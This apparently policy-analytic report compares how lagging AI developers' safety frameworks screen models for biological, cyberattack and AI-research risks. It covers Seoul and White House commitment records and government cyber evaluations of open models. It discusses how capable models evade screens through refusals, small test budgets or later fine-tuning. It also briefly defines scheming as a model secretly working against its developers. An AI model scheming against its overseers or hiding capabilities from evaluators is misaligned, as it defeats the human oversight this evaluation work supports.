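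### One model under three companies' rules

The differences between the screens are easiest to see with a single model. Suppose a company finishes a mid-range general-purpose model in 2026, with these invented characteristics:

- Its training took 3 × 10^25 operations.
- It solves 62% of LiveCodeBench.
- It trails the leading models on every general benchmark, and nobody expected otherwise.
- On open biology benchmarks it scores 45%. An outside company's model, which thorough tests placed definitely below both the biological and the cyberattack thresholds, scores 52%.
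- On open cyberattack benchmarks it scores 40%, and the same outside model scores 33%.

Under G42's rule, the presumption applies to the model in biology because it does worse than a model already judged safe. It does better than the outside model in cyberattack, so G42 can't rely on the presumption there and would have to use its other preliminary results to rule out a dangerous capability, or test the model in depth.

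Under Microsoft's 2025 rule, the model would probably not have been assessed at all, because its training used less than 10^26 operations and no team was aiming for the frontier. Under the 2026 rule, it would get the leading indicator assessment, because its training used more than 10^25 operations, the threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. It would probably get no further testing, since a model that trails on every general benchmark hardly shows frontier capabilities.

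Under Magic's rule, 62% is above 50%, so the company would need a full set of dangerous-capability tests before going much further.

| Rules | Result of the screen | Biology | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | Different for each hazard | Presumed below the threshold | In-depth tests, unless preliminary results rule the capability out |
| Microsoft, 2025 | No screen required | No deeper assessment | No deeper assessment |
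| Microsoft, 2026 | Screened, probably without reaching "frontier capabilities" | Probably no deeper assessment | Probably no deeper assessment |
| Magic | Over the line | Full tests, if Magic includes biology | Full tests |

(Magic lists biological weapons only as "potentially" one of its threats of concern, hence the condition in the last row.)

If the model solved 48% of LiveCodeBench instead of 62% and was otherwise unchanged, Magic's framework would require no tests, even though the model would know just as much biology. G42's result would stay the same as in the table, because G42 uses benchmarks for each hazard. The model is equally dangerous in every row of the table, and only the companies' rules differ. An outsider who learned that a company had "followed its framework" would therefore need to know which framework before concluding that anyone had tested the model at all.

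### How a dangerous model can pass a screen

A general benchmark can miss a specialised skill. The clearest cases are biological design tools, such as AlphaFold2, which predicts the structure of proteins. Anterola and colleagues point out that language models mostly make it easier to get the information needed to make a weapon, while design tools bear more directly on the biological agent itself. A protein model would score nothing on LiveCodeBench, and it would also fall outside the Seoul definition because it isn't general-purpose. G42 concedes that there is less research on how to test such tools, but considers it critical to develop measures for them.

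A model can be further ahead in one skill than in another, even within the same field. Anterola and colleagues cite an outside analysis that put Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model of April 2026, about seven months ahead of the trend in writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw). Its lead in finding the flaws was less clear. A test of one skill would have given a poor estimate of the other, and a test of general reasoning might have been even worse. Microsoft considers general benchmarks the most useful early indicator today, but intends to screen for dangerous capabilities more directly as tests for them mature.

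Weak elicitation can make a capable model look harmless. A model that refuses to answer questions about pathogens will do badly on a pathogen test even if it knows the answers, and a user who later gets around the refusals will get those answers. METR notes that testers can train the model not to refuse before they test it. In Microsoft's framework, elicitation is part of the deeper assessment, so a model that is ruled out by the initial screen may never get it. G42 says it may test a model built for Arabic or Hindi in that language, which is sensible because its models might do worse in English.

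How well a model does on a test also depends on the time and money spent on testing. In one test, developed outside the companies, a model must complete 32 steps to take over a simulated corporate network. Anterola and colleagues report that models did up to 59% better when the testers raised their budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and that the gains showed no sign of levelling off. A company that stops at 10 million tokens will underestimate what an attacker with a bigger budget could do with the same model.

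Small numbers of trials cause a similar problem. Claude Opus 4.6 did not complete the whole attack in any of its ten attempts, and Anterola and colleagues list its success rate as below 5%, but ten failures are too few to establish that. They are compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%, by the zero-numerator formula (1 − 0.05^(1/10)). The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, first reported that Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and later reported six of ten. The difference could be mostly luck. A screen that ran the test only once or twice might easily have recorded no completions.

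Fine-tuning after the screen can add new capabilities. Microsoft now screens fine-tuned models, but only when the fine-tuning uses more than a third as much computing as the base model did. For the hypothetical model above, that would be 10^25 operations. A team that spent 1% of the original computing on virology papers and laboratory protocols would use 3 × 10^23, far below the limit, and might still change the model's virology capabilities considerably. If Microsoft already had the model in scope, the six-monthly repeat should eventually cover the new version, though with the same general benchmarks. The problem is harder for companies that publish their weights, because anyone can fine-tune the model without the developer knowing. Under its framework, OpenAI addresses this by including fine-tuning when it tests a model whose weights it plans to release.

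Under its presumption, G42 inherits any mistake in the outside company's test. If the outside tester failed to bring out a dangerous skill, every G42 model that scores a little lower will pass for the same wrong reason, and rerunning the benchmark won't reveal the error. A lower benchmark score is also only indirect evidence that a model is less dangerous, because the outside model might have lost marks on the questions that matter most for weapons while the G42 model lost them elsewhere.

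The choice of outside model also matters. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 met its "High" biological threshold, but treated the model as if it did. Google DeepMind assessed Gemini 3 Pro, released later that year, as not having reached its own biological threshold. A company with a model weaker than both could cite Google DeepMind's assessment to support the presumption, but not OpenAI's. Neither assessment used G42's threshold, and "not reached" may be a weaker finding than "definitively below", so a careful company would want more evidence before skipping its own tests.

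### The case for screening anyway

Despite these weaknesses, fully testing every model would be wasteful. Microsoft develops a wide range of models, many of them built to be fast and cheap to run. Testing whether a small meeting-transcription model can design a pathogen would take up specialists whom the company needs for its strongest models. A model that fails an easy test rarely needs a hard one. A lagging developer with a small safety team may realistically have to choose between screening its models and not testing them at all.

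METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for developers well behind the leaders, is an attempt to keep the savings from lighter testing while closing some of the loopholes. A company that adopts it starts low-cost evaluations immediately, even if it has no frontier model. It moves on to more thorough tests, with safeguards and security to match, when its models are no longer "pre-frontier". The light measures are meant for models substantially behind "cutting-edge AI models or any hazardous AI models". A company eighteen months behind the leaders might be well behind the cutting edge but about level with the first models that their developers treated as hazardous. Since the comparison includes hazardous models, that company couldn't claim the lighter treatment merely because the leaders had moved on.

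G42's screen comes closest to this of those in use, because it compares models with a safe model, not the world's best, on benchmarks for the particular hazard. It would be stronger if G42 named the outside model and published both sets of scores so others could check the comparison. Nobody can argue about Magic's fixed score, but it comes from a programming test. Microsoft's 2025 rule was the hardest to defend on grounds of cost, since it excused a model for trailing the leaders even when the leaders' own models had become dangerous. Whether the 2026 version is better depends on what Microsoft now means by "frontier capabilities".

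### How high each company sets its threshold

Even a thorough test gives only one end of the distance that makes up a company's slack. The other end is the threshold, and each company chooses its own. The frameworks' biological thresholds are fairly similar, but their thresholds for automating AI research differ widely:

| Company and level | What the model must be able to do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | Help every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer working as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
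| Microsoft, "High" | Do several days' worth of varied human work on its own, or most coding tasks at expert level |
| Anthropic, version 2.2, lower level | Fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic |
| Magic | Dramatically speed up the growth of effective computing power, or replace high-level researchers |
| Amazon | Replace human researchers and fully automate the creation of frontier models that would pose severe risks |

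A model as useful as a good engineering assistant would reach OpenAI's lower threshold but fall well short of Amazon's. Amazon has only one threshold in this area, which is roughly level with OpenAI's upper one, "Critical". Both require full automation. For the same model, Amazon's first duty would therefore begin at about the point where OpenAI's second, stricter set began. Amazon may have good reasons to focus on the most extreme case, but a clean record under its threshold would be less impressive than the same record under OpenAI's.

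Some thresholds also rise over time. Amazon measures a model's help with biological weapons against whatever research and tools are publicly available, so better public tools leave less for its model to add. OpenAI uses a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. Other companies have gone further than Amazon, with marginal-risk clauses that refer to competitors' models.

In the extreme case, a company's policy has no threshold for a capability. Anterola and colleagues compare two models released sixteen days apart in April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview. On the 32-step network attack, both completed about 22 steps on average. GPT-5.5 finished the attack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as "High" for cyberattack, added safeguards, started a special-access programme for trusted users and published its test results. Anterola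 and colleagues judge that Mythos Preview would also have met OpenAI's definition of "High". Anthropic's policy had no cyberattack threshold, so it required no response.

The companies' own words support part of this account. METR's quotation of OpenAI's "High" level matches the one in the paper. In a passage from version 2.2 of its policy that METR also quotes, Anthropic listed cyber operations as a capability needing further investigation, left the threshold undecided and promised continued assessment. The claim that version 3.0 then dropped the category is Anterola and colleagues' own reading. The comparison is also narrow, because it contrasts a company that had a cyberattack threshold with one that had none, and both were at the frontier. Anthropic could still restrict a model by choice without a threshold, but no published promise would oblige it to.

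A lagging developer's model may have plenty of slack partly because the developer set a generous threshold, just as a more capable model can have unlimited slack because its developer set no threshold. An outsider can separate the effect of low capability from that of a generous threshold only by comparing the model with another developer's threshold as well as its own developer's.

Loose wording can have the same effect as a high threshold. Anthropic's upper biological threshold concerns significant help to expert-backed teams seeking weapons far worse than past catastrophes. Anterola and colleagues quote the company's statement, in its document on Claude Opus 4.7, that "many models already" give such help if the wording is taken at face value. Anthropic considers that reading too literal, does not regard the threshold as crossed, and expects to revise the text. It may be right about what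 the threshold was meant to cover. But under similar wording, a company with a much weaker model could use the same test results to place it either at the threshold or far below it, depending on which reading the company preferred.

Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum to deal with this. Any company would have to strengthen its safeguards once one of its models completed the 32-step attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, with a budget of 100 million tokens and the same testing set-up for everyone. Both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would have triggered it. They require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero so that one lucky attempt can't trigger the rule, but the Clopper–Pearson interval they chose meets that condition after a single success (the lower end is about 0.3% for one success in ten). Requiring two or three completions would come closer to their aim.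 Lagging developers would also gain something from such a rule, since a company whose models never got past the early steps could publish that result and it would be comparable with other companies' results.

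## What lagging developers owe before any threshold, and their record

A company with weak models can still break its commitments, because the Seoul signatories also took on duties that apply before a model reaches any capability threshold. For example, outsiders can check whether a company that promised in May 2024 to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit did so. Lagging developers' records on these duties vary widely.

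### Seven standing duties in the Seoul text

Seven of the promises in the UK government's text are standing duties that an outsider might try to check. Read literally, two of them don't apply to a lagging company because they are limited to frontier models.

| Duty | Can a company with no frontier model fail it? | What failure would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework (opening paragraph) | Yes | No framework by the Paris summit |
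| Set thresholds for intolerable risk (II) | Yes | A framework without any |
| Assess models before deployment (I) | Not on a literal reading | A release with no risk assessment |
| Monitor how close a model is to a threshold (II) | Not on a literal reading | No measurement of the distance |
| Assign responsibility and resources (VI) | Yes | Nobody has the job, or nobody has time for it |
| Report publicly on how it carries out the commitments (VII) | Yes | Silence, with no reason given |
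| Explain what part outsiders play (VIII) | Yes | No explanation at all |

A signatory must set thresholds, explain how it decided on them, and give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose an intolerable risk. It should also word the thresholds so that somebody can assess whether a model has crossed them. A company can do all of this years before it has a model that comes close to crossing them, since it only has to work out what it would refuse to release.

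A lagging developer's best defence is that its models are well below the thresholds. If it avoids the duties to assess and monitor by saying that it has no frontier model, it won't have the evidence to support that defence. Its own framework may still require the tests, as Amazon's does if "frontier" there means Amazon's own most capable models.

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company has given its safety staff enough people and money. The duties to report and explain are easier to check, but they are also easy to meet. Under Paragraph VIII, signatories should explain how outsiders take part "if at all", so a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so. A company that withholds sensitive details from the public should still share them with trusted bodies such as its home government, but the public can't confirm that it does.

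Signatories also affirmed a list of "current best practices", which include having staff and outsiders attack a model to find severe threats, guarding unreleased weights against hackers and disloyal employees, rewarding people who report flaws, and publishing what a model can and cannot do. These duties start before any threshold is crossed, although the frontier limit applies to them too. Many of them repeat promises companies made to the White House in 2023, for which there is a more detailed record.

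Some other commitments are not limited to frontier models. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a pledge that seventeen Chinese companies signed in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance. The signatories included Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never signed the Seoul commitments. The companies promised to "conduct safety assessments before models and services are made public" and to keep testing throughout a model's life. The passages that Zhang and colleagues quote make no exception for models behind the frontier. On paper, then, DeepSeek must assess every model it releases, while a Seoul signatory with a weaker model may not have to assess it at all.

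That pledge is vaguer about what the companies must look for. It mentions security assessments, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and alignment checks, but a company could do all three without asking whether its model could help someone make a weapon. An updated version from July 2025 adds the abuse of AI "in frontier fields", which Zhang and colleagues read as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. They also note that DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills but did not publish the results, so outsiders can't check them.

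### Who has published a framework

Publishing a framework is the easiest of these duties to check. The table divides the twenty signatories according to METR's count of December 2025.

| | Published a framework | No framework in METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in May 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Z.ai |
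| Joined in February 2025 | Magic, Nvidia | MiniMax, 01.AI |

In June 2026, Zhang and colleagues gave the same total and wrote that the other eight had failed to honour their commitment. They include all three Chinese signatories, Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI. But the paper takes its count from METR, so it may not reflect changes in the first half of 2026. Mistral and Z.ai had still published none by 3 June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its index. Any of the eight may have published one since these checks.

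Five of the ten lagging signatories have published a framework: Amazon, Cohere, G42, Microsoft and Naver. Cohere's and Naver's frameworks have no capability thresholds. This doesn't necessarily break the Seoul promise, which allows other kinds of threshold, but the two companies would have to show that their frameworks include another kind.

Having weaker models doesn't explain why some developers haven't published frameworks. The Future of Life Institute chooses companies for its index mainly for the strength of their models and partly for regional balance. Its nine companies include Z.ai and Mistral but not Naver or G42, both of which have published frameworks. Magic, a start-up, had also published one, while IBM and Samsung, which have far more staff, had not.

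In its reply to the Future of Life Institute's survey, Z.ai chose the answer that it had no official framework published "(yet)". It said it had an internal plan for keeping very advanced AI under control but had not published it because the field was developing quickly and many uncertainties remained about the solutions. It also reported that it could return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within twelve hours and had held a live emergency drill in the past year. Its chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

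These answers suggest that Z.ai takes the subject seriously, although the Institute could not verify them. But uncertainty is a poor reason not to publish a framework, because the Seoul text lets a signatory change its approach later if it explains why, and twelve other companies published frameworks despite the same uncertainty.

Mistral might have a framework that the public has not seen. According to the Institute, Mistral has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which developers of the most powerful models supply a framework to the EU's AI Office. A private framework would be better than none, but it would not meet the Seoul commitment, because the exception for sensitive details doesn't cover the framework itself.

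Failing to publish a framework is stronger evidence against a company's reliability than publishing one is in its favour, because publishing is so easy. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a reliable company publishes on time with probability 0.9 and an unreliable one with probability 0.5. An outsider who starts with a 0.50 probability that a company is reliable would raise it to 0.64 if the company published and lower it to 0.17 if it didn't. But 0.17 is probably too low. Some companies may have sincerely believed that the commitments did not yet apply to them, and a company that neglects paperwork might still hold back a dangerous model.

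### Which dangerous-capability tests companies have reported

For most laggards, publishing a framework is only a start, because it doesn't show how close their models are to a threshold. The Future of Life Institute's index is the most useful source on this. Its staff gathered public documents and survey answers on 37 indicators, and seven outside experts graded the nine companies. One set of indicators records what each company has disclosed about dangerous-capability tests of its flagship model. The table gives the Institute's findings for four models in three of the five areas it examined.

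| Model | Biology and chemistry | Cyberattack | Automating AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Below the alert threshold | Reached the alert threshold but not the capability threshold | Below the alert threshold |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | Test scores, no risk level assigned | Test scores, no risk level assigned | Not mentioned |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | No details of any evaluation | One benchmark score | Not mentioned |
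| Mistral Large 3 (Mistral) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

(An alert threshold is an early-warning level that a model reaches before the capability threshold itself.)

Google DeepMind is a leader, but its results show what a lagging developer could publish about a model that falls short of a threshold. The company tested whether Gemini 3.1 Pro could speed up AI research using five of the seven tasks in RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks that each take a person several hours. It left out the other two because they need internet access. The model did better than Gemini 3 Pro, but its average score was still below the alert threshold, and the company concluded that the model was unlikely to speed up AI progress much.

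Other researchers could check some of this by running the same tasks on the released version, because readers know which benchmark the company used, which tasks it dropped and what software it built around the model. For the outside testers' findings, readers have to rely on Google DeepMind, which writes the summary and has the final say over its contents. None of the nine companies mentions an independent review of its own safety evaluations, so this weakness is not limited to lagging developers.

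xAI did part of the job. It published results for Grok 4.1 on tests of biological knowledge, laboratory troubleshooting and cyberattack skills, and compared them with other models' results. But it didn't assign the model a risk level under its own framework, so readers have to decide for themselves how far Grok 4.1 is from xAI's thresholds.

The only relevant score the index reports for GLM-5 is the 43.2% that Z.ai announced on CyberGym, a public benchmark of whether AI can find vulnerabilities in real open-source software. The Institute does not count this as risk assessment. The benchmark is a reasonable choice, since Anthropic uses it among its own cyberattack tests for Claude Opus 4.7, but Z.ai has published no threshold to compare the score with, so it has not said what it would do if a later model scored 80%. In biology and chemistry, the index reports that Z.ai released the same version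 of the model that went through its final round of safety evaluations. This implies that the company ran some, but the index gives no details of them. Z.ai also told the Institute that it commissioned no outside testing before release.

The Institute found no mention of dangerous-capability tests for Mistral Large 3 in any of the five areas, which also include manipulation and scheming (a model secretly working against its developers). It also found nothing about elicitation, outside testing before release or rewards for people who find flaws in the model's behaviour. Mistral ranked last of the nine companies, with an F overall, while Z.ai ranked fifth with a D-minus. Both received an F for risk assessment.

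Mistral said that the framework behind the index didn't suit its approach to developing models, according to eNCA's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*, an AFP news agency story. Mistral publishes models that users can download and modify. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, told AFP that his organisation had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about its survey and received no reply.

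Mistral has a point about some of the indicators. One covers whether a company prevents users from removing safeguards by fine-tuning, but a company can do little to prevent this once it has released its weights. Others are only loosely related to safety, such as whether a company answered the Institute's own survey.

But the objection doesn't justify less testing. A developer that can't take a model back has more reason to test it before release, and such tests are possible. OpenAI told the Institute that it had fine-tuned gpt-oss, whose weights it published, to be better at biology and cyberattacks so that it could estimate the worst that others could do with it. It did not do this for GPT-5.5, whose weights it keeps private. The three Chinese companies in the index also publish open models, as eNCA notes, and all three scored slightly higher than Mistral. Openness also doesn't explain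 why Mistral had not published the framework it had promised.

A developer may have run tests that it does not mention. The Future of Life Institute says that because it relies on public information, it finds it hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. Mistral may have tested its model and kept the results private, or it may have run no tests because it considered the model too weak to need them. Either way, outsiders cannot tell how much slack the model has. Chinese developers seldom publish such results either. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety in China, which found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published any results from their risk evaluations.

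### How much the published frameworks promise

A company that has published a framework may still have promised very little in it. For the French nonprofit SaferAI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and who is in charge. Each score comes with quotations from the framework and suggestions for improvement.

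Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers acknowledge that such low scores may be natural in a young field, since the other industries have had decades of practice. They also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best practice found in any of the twelve frameworks on each criterion.

That calculation matters for lagging developers because most of the gap does not depend on how good a company's models are. The gap was widest for governance, where the best existing practices would earn 75% and the median company earned 20%. Governance includes a senior executive responsible for risk, an internal audit team and board oversight. A company whose best model is two years behind can still appoint a risk officer, and it can copy another company's wording for free.

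On some of these criteria, lagging developers did better than some of the leaders. Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive risk officer. Cohere, G42 and Microsoft each scored 25% because their frameworks mention a similar role without describing it in detail. The other eight companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, scored zero. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors. METR had credited all twelve frameworks with accountability measures, but Stelling and colleagues looked for specific ones.

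The study also shows that most of the frameworks leave companies discretion over major decisions like pausing development by using phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". They often don't say who makes the final decision. All twelve companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they are willing to accept. Such vague language would make it hard to tell whether a company had kept its promise even after one of its models reached a threshold.

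Cohere came last under SaferAI's criteria, which concern the management of catastrophic risk. A framework about other risks loses marks even if it handles them well. Cohere's framework emphasizes risks such as insecure code, which is a reasonable choice for a company that sells to businesses, because a bank that uses its software is much more likely to suffer from insecure code than from a novel pathogen.

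But Cohere also signed the Seoul commitments, which call for a framework "focused on severe risks" with thresholds for when those risks become intolerable. The text doesn't define "severe", and Cohere could argue that child sexual exploitation, which its framework covers, is severe by any standard. It would be harder to argue that the signatories had biased or insecure output in mind when they promised not to develop some models at all. The low score therefore fairly reflects how little the framework offers on catastrophic risk, though it is little indication of how carefully Cohere treats its customers.

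Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored what companies had written down, which may differ from what companies do, that they looked for the presence of commitments more than their quality, and that scoring involved judgement. SaferAI helped develop G42's framework, so its assessment of that company is not fully independent. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators in its own grades for safety frameworks, although the institute's own panel does the scoring. If both rate a framework as weak, that should not count as two independent findings.

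### What companies did after their promises to the White House

The best evidence on whether companies carried out standing duties comes from eight earlier voluntary commitments, none of which depended on a model reaching a dangerous level of capability. Fifteen companies made them to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments covered testing, information sharing, the security of model weights, rewards for reporting flaws, the labelling of AI-generated content, public reporting and two kinds of research.

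In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. They searched for evidence that each of the sixteen companies had met each indicator, accepting only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. If they found no sufficient document, the company scored zero on that indicator.

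The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple scored lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed less than six months before the cut-off. Microsoft and Amazon were among the top six, each with at least 60%. Both are behind the leaders in the models they build themselves, so a company can lag in capability and still do much of what it promised.

Microsoft and Amazon are only two companies, and they have other advantages. All of the top six companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which helps them share information, and were among the first seven to sign, which gave them more time than most. They can also afford large policy and security teams. A small developer with the same intentions might publish less and score lower. Still, Microsoft's and Amazon's records would be hard to explain if lagging developers generally ignored their standing duties.

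The companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, averaging 17%. The researchers looked for three things: cybersecurity practices, a programme to detect insider threats and limits on which staff could reach the weights. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero, including Cohere, IBM and Nvidia. The other five, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, earned eight points between them, out of 48 available across all sixteen companies. These scores, too, do not divide neatly between leaders and laggards, because Meta also scored zero.

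A zero here could mean that a company had poor security or that it said nothing about it. Wang and colleagues note that companies may have security reasons for not describing how they protect their weights, and that the commitments did not require them to publish this information. They also consider the promise a bad fit for companies that largely don't develop models. The results might be better today, since by December 2025 METR had found provisions on securing weights in the frameworks of Cohere, Meta and Nvidia, although a promise in a framework is weaker evidence than a description of security already in place.

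The White House commitments also show that limiting commitments to frontier models is a choice. The first seven companies made promises only about models more powerful than the industry's existing frontier, so a company that never overtook the leaders could have claimed that it owed nothing. When eight more companies signed in September 2023, including Cohere, IBM and Nvidia, the White House changed the comparison to the company's own most advanced model. Under that wording, a lagging developer has duties whenever it improves on its own best model. Eight months later, the comparison in the Seoul text was again with the most advanced models in existence.

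## What happens when a lagging developer reaches a threshold

A fixed threshold doesn't move when the leaders improve, so a company that always stays a year behind them will still reach it a year after they do. Reaching it may or may not change what the company does, depending on what its framework still requires by then.

### How far behind the followers are

The broadest estimate of the lag is for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared these with closed models in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026). They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. From January 2026, the best open models were behind by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of three months.

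The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) measured a longer lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model. On nine benchmarks covering cyberattack skills, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, CAISI found it about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked only about two months behind.

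Part of the difference may come from the tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large as public benchmarks suggest. If that applies to Epoch's figure, four months would become nearly eight, which is close to CAISI's result. Tests can also overstate the gap, according to the same analysis, because testers who run Chinese models through outside hosting companies may get a degraded version. CAISI avoided this by running DeepSeek's weights itself.

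In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were four to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyberattack skills (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*). Open models from most of 2025 had been six to ten months behind in the institute's internal tests. The institute cautions against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from these results.

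These figures all concern the best open models, from companies such as Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Z.ai, so they don't describe a typical lagging developer. Of those three companies, only Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments. Cohere, Amazon or Microsoft could be much further behind, and the average for the best open models would not show it.

Mistral, a slower company, released the closed model Mistral Medium 3 in May 2025. Epoch AI gives it 135.4 points on the same index, about level with OpenAI's o1-preview, which came out eight months earlier. The margin of error runs from 126 to 140, so the true lag at that date could have been five months or well over a year. Mistral has released stronger models since, so the score does not show where the company stands now.

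### From the leaders' dates to the followers'

Leading developers began adding safeguards under their frameworks in 2025. On 22 May that year, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under "AI Safety Level 3", a stricter set of safeguards and security measures. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a web browser, as "High" in biology. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as "High" in cyberattack. In September 2026, it said Astra was its first model to reach "Critical" in cyberattack.

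Only the last of these was a finding that a model had reached the threshold. In the other cases, the companies acted as a precaution. Anthropic said it was still determining whether Claude Opus 4 had definitively passed the threshold.

If the followers' lag stays constant, adding it to each date gives a rough forecast of when they will have comparable models. The last column shows this forecast for a hypothetical company eighteen months behind.

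| Leader's trigger event | Date | 4 months behind | 8 months behind | 18 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Level 3 safeguards | May 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | November 2026 |
| OpenAI, "High" in biology | July 2025 | November 2025 | March 2026 | January 2027 |
| OpenAI, "High" in cyberattack | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 | August 2027 |
| OpenAI, "Critical" in cyberattack | September 2026 | January 2027 | May 2027 | March 2028 |

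Followers may cross a threshold later than the table suggests, because a leader that acts as a precaution may do so before its model crosses the threshold. A follower might also cross earlier if it catches up faster in the relevant field than in general. UK AISI says its measurement does not predict whether open models will match the large jumps in cyberattack ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

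Followers' general scores are consistent with the earlier dates in the table. Claude Opus 4 scores 143.4 on Epoch's index. By the end of 2025, Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai had each released an open model scoring between 144.6 and 146.5, although the margins of error overlap.

Mistral was further back, but its models' scores rose 14 points in the 14 months up to Mistral Medium 3, which scored 8 points below Claude Opus 4. At that rate, Mistral would have closed the gap in about eight months, by January 2026. A line through two uncertain scores is a poor forecast, but it shows how little time a company that far behind could have before it reaches the same level.

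But a general score can't show that a model has reached a biological threshold. OpenAI's o3 scores 147.3, higher than any of the models above, but OpenAI released it in April 2025, three months before the company first treated a model as "High" in biology. The scores show that followers have had models of roughly the relevant general strength for some time, which is a good reason to test those models for the dangerous capability itself.

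### What independent testers found

Government testers have done this for cyberattacks. UK AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. The easiest tasks suited someone like a data analyst, while the hardest required ten years of security experience. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as GPT-5.3-Codex at all four difficulty levels.

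OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" four months earlier. On short tasks, then, a follower caught up at the time predicted in the table. OpenAI had used that label as a precaution, so this doesn't prove that GLM-5.2 meets OpenAI's definition of "High." But a company as cautious as OpenAI would have added safeguards to a model like GLM-5.2.

GLM-5.2 did less well in long attacks. In the 32-step network attack, it matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. UK AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer tests of this kind. The institute also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for a particular step or because it loses track of a long plan. The testers made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so both results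 may be slight underestimates.

American testers reached a similar conclusion. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model about as capable at cyberattacks as Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

Z.ai had no published threshold that required it to act on GLM-5.2, and according to CAISI it reported no cyberattack benchmark results for the model. The model refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests CAISI gave it. It refused none of the ten tasks that asked it to develop working exploits without stating a malicious purpose.

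Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026, was stronger still. In the UK AISI and CAISI *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model reached an average of step 17 in the 32-step attack, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. AISI and CAISI concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders, and its designers had built in a route through it.

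Kimi K3 was much weaker at developing exploits. On a benchmark of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, it never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome. The leading models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

Whether Kimi K3 has crossed a threshold depends on which threshold is used. Its single success in ten attempts would meet the common minimum that Anterola and colleagues proposed, but not a stricter version requiring two successes. Either way, its developer, Moonshot, has no duty under the Seoul commitments.

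There is much less evidence about biology. GLM-5.2 answered more of CAISI's sensitive biological questions than the American models did, and in more detail. But CAISI measured how readily the model answered, not whether the answers were right, so a model that confidently gave useless instructions would do as badly as one that gave a working recipe. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro included general science questions but no test of help with biological weapons, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 covered only cyberattack.

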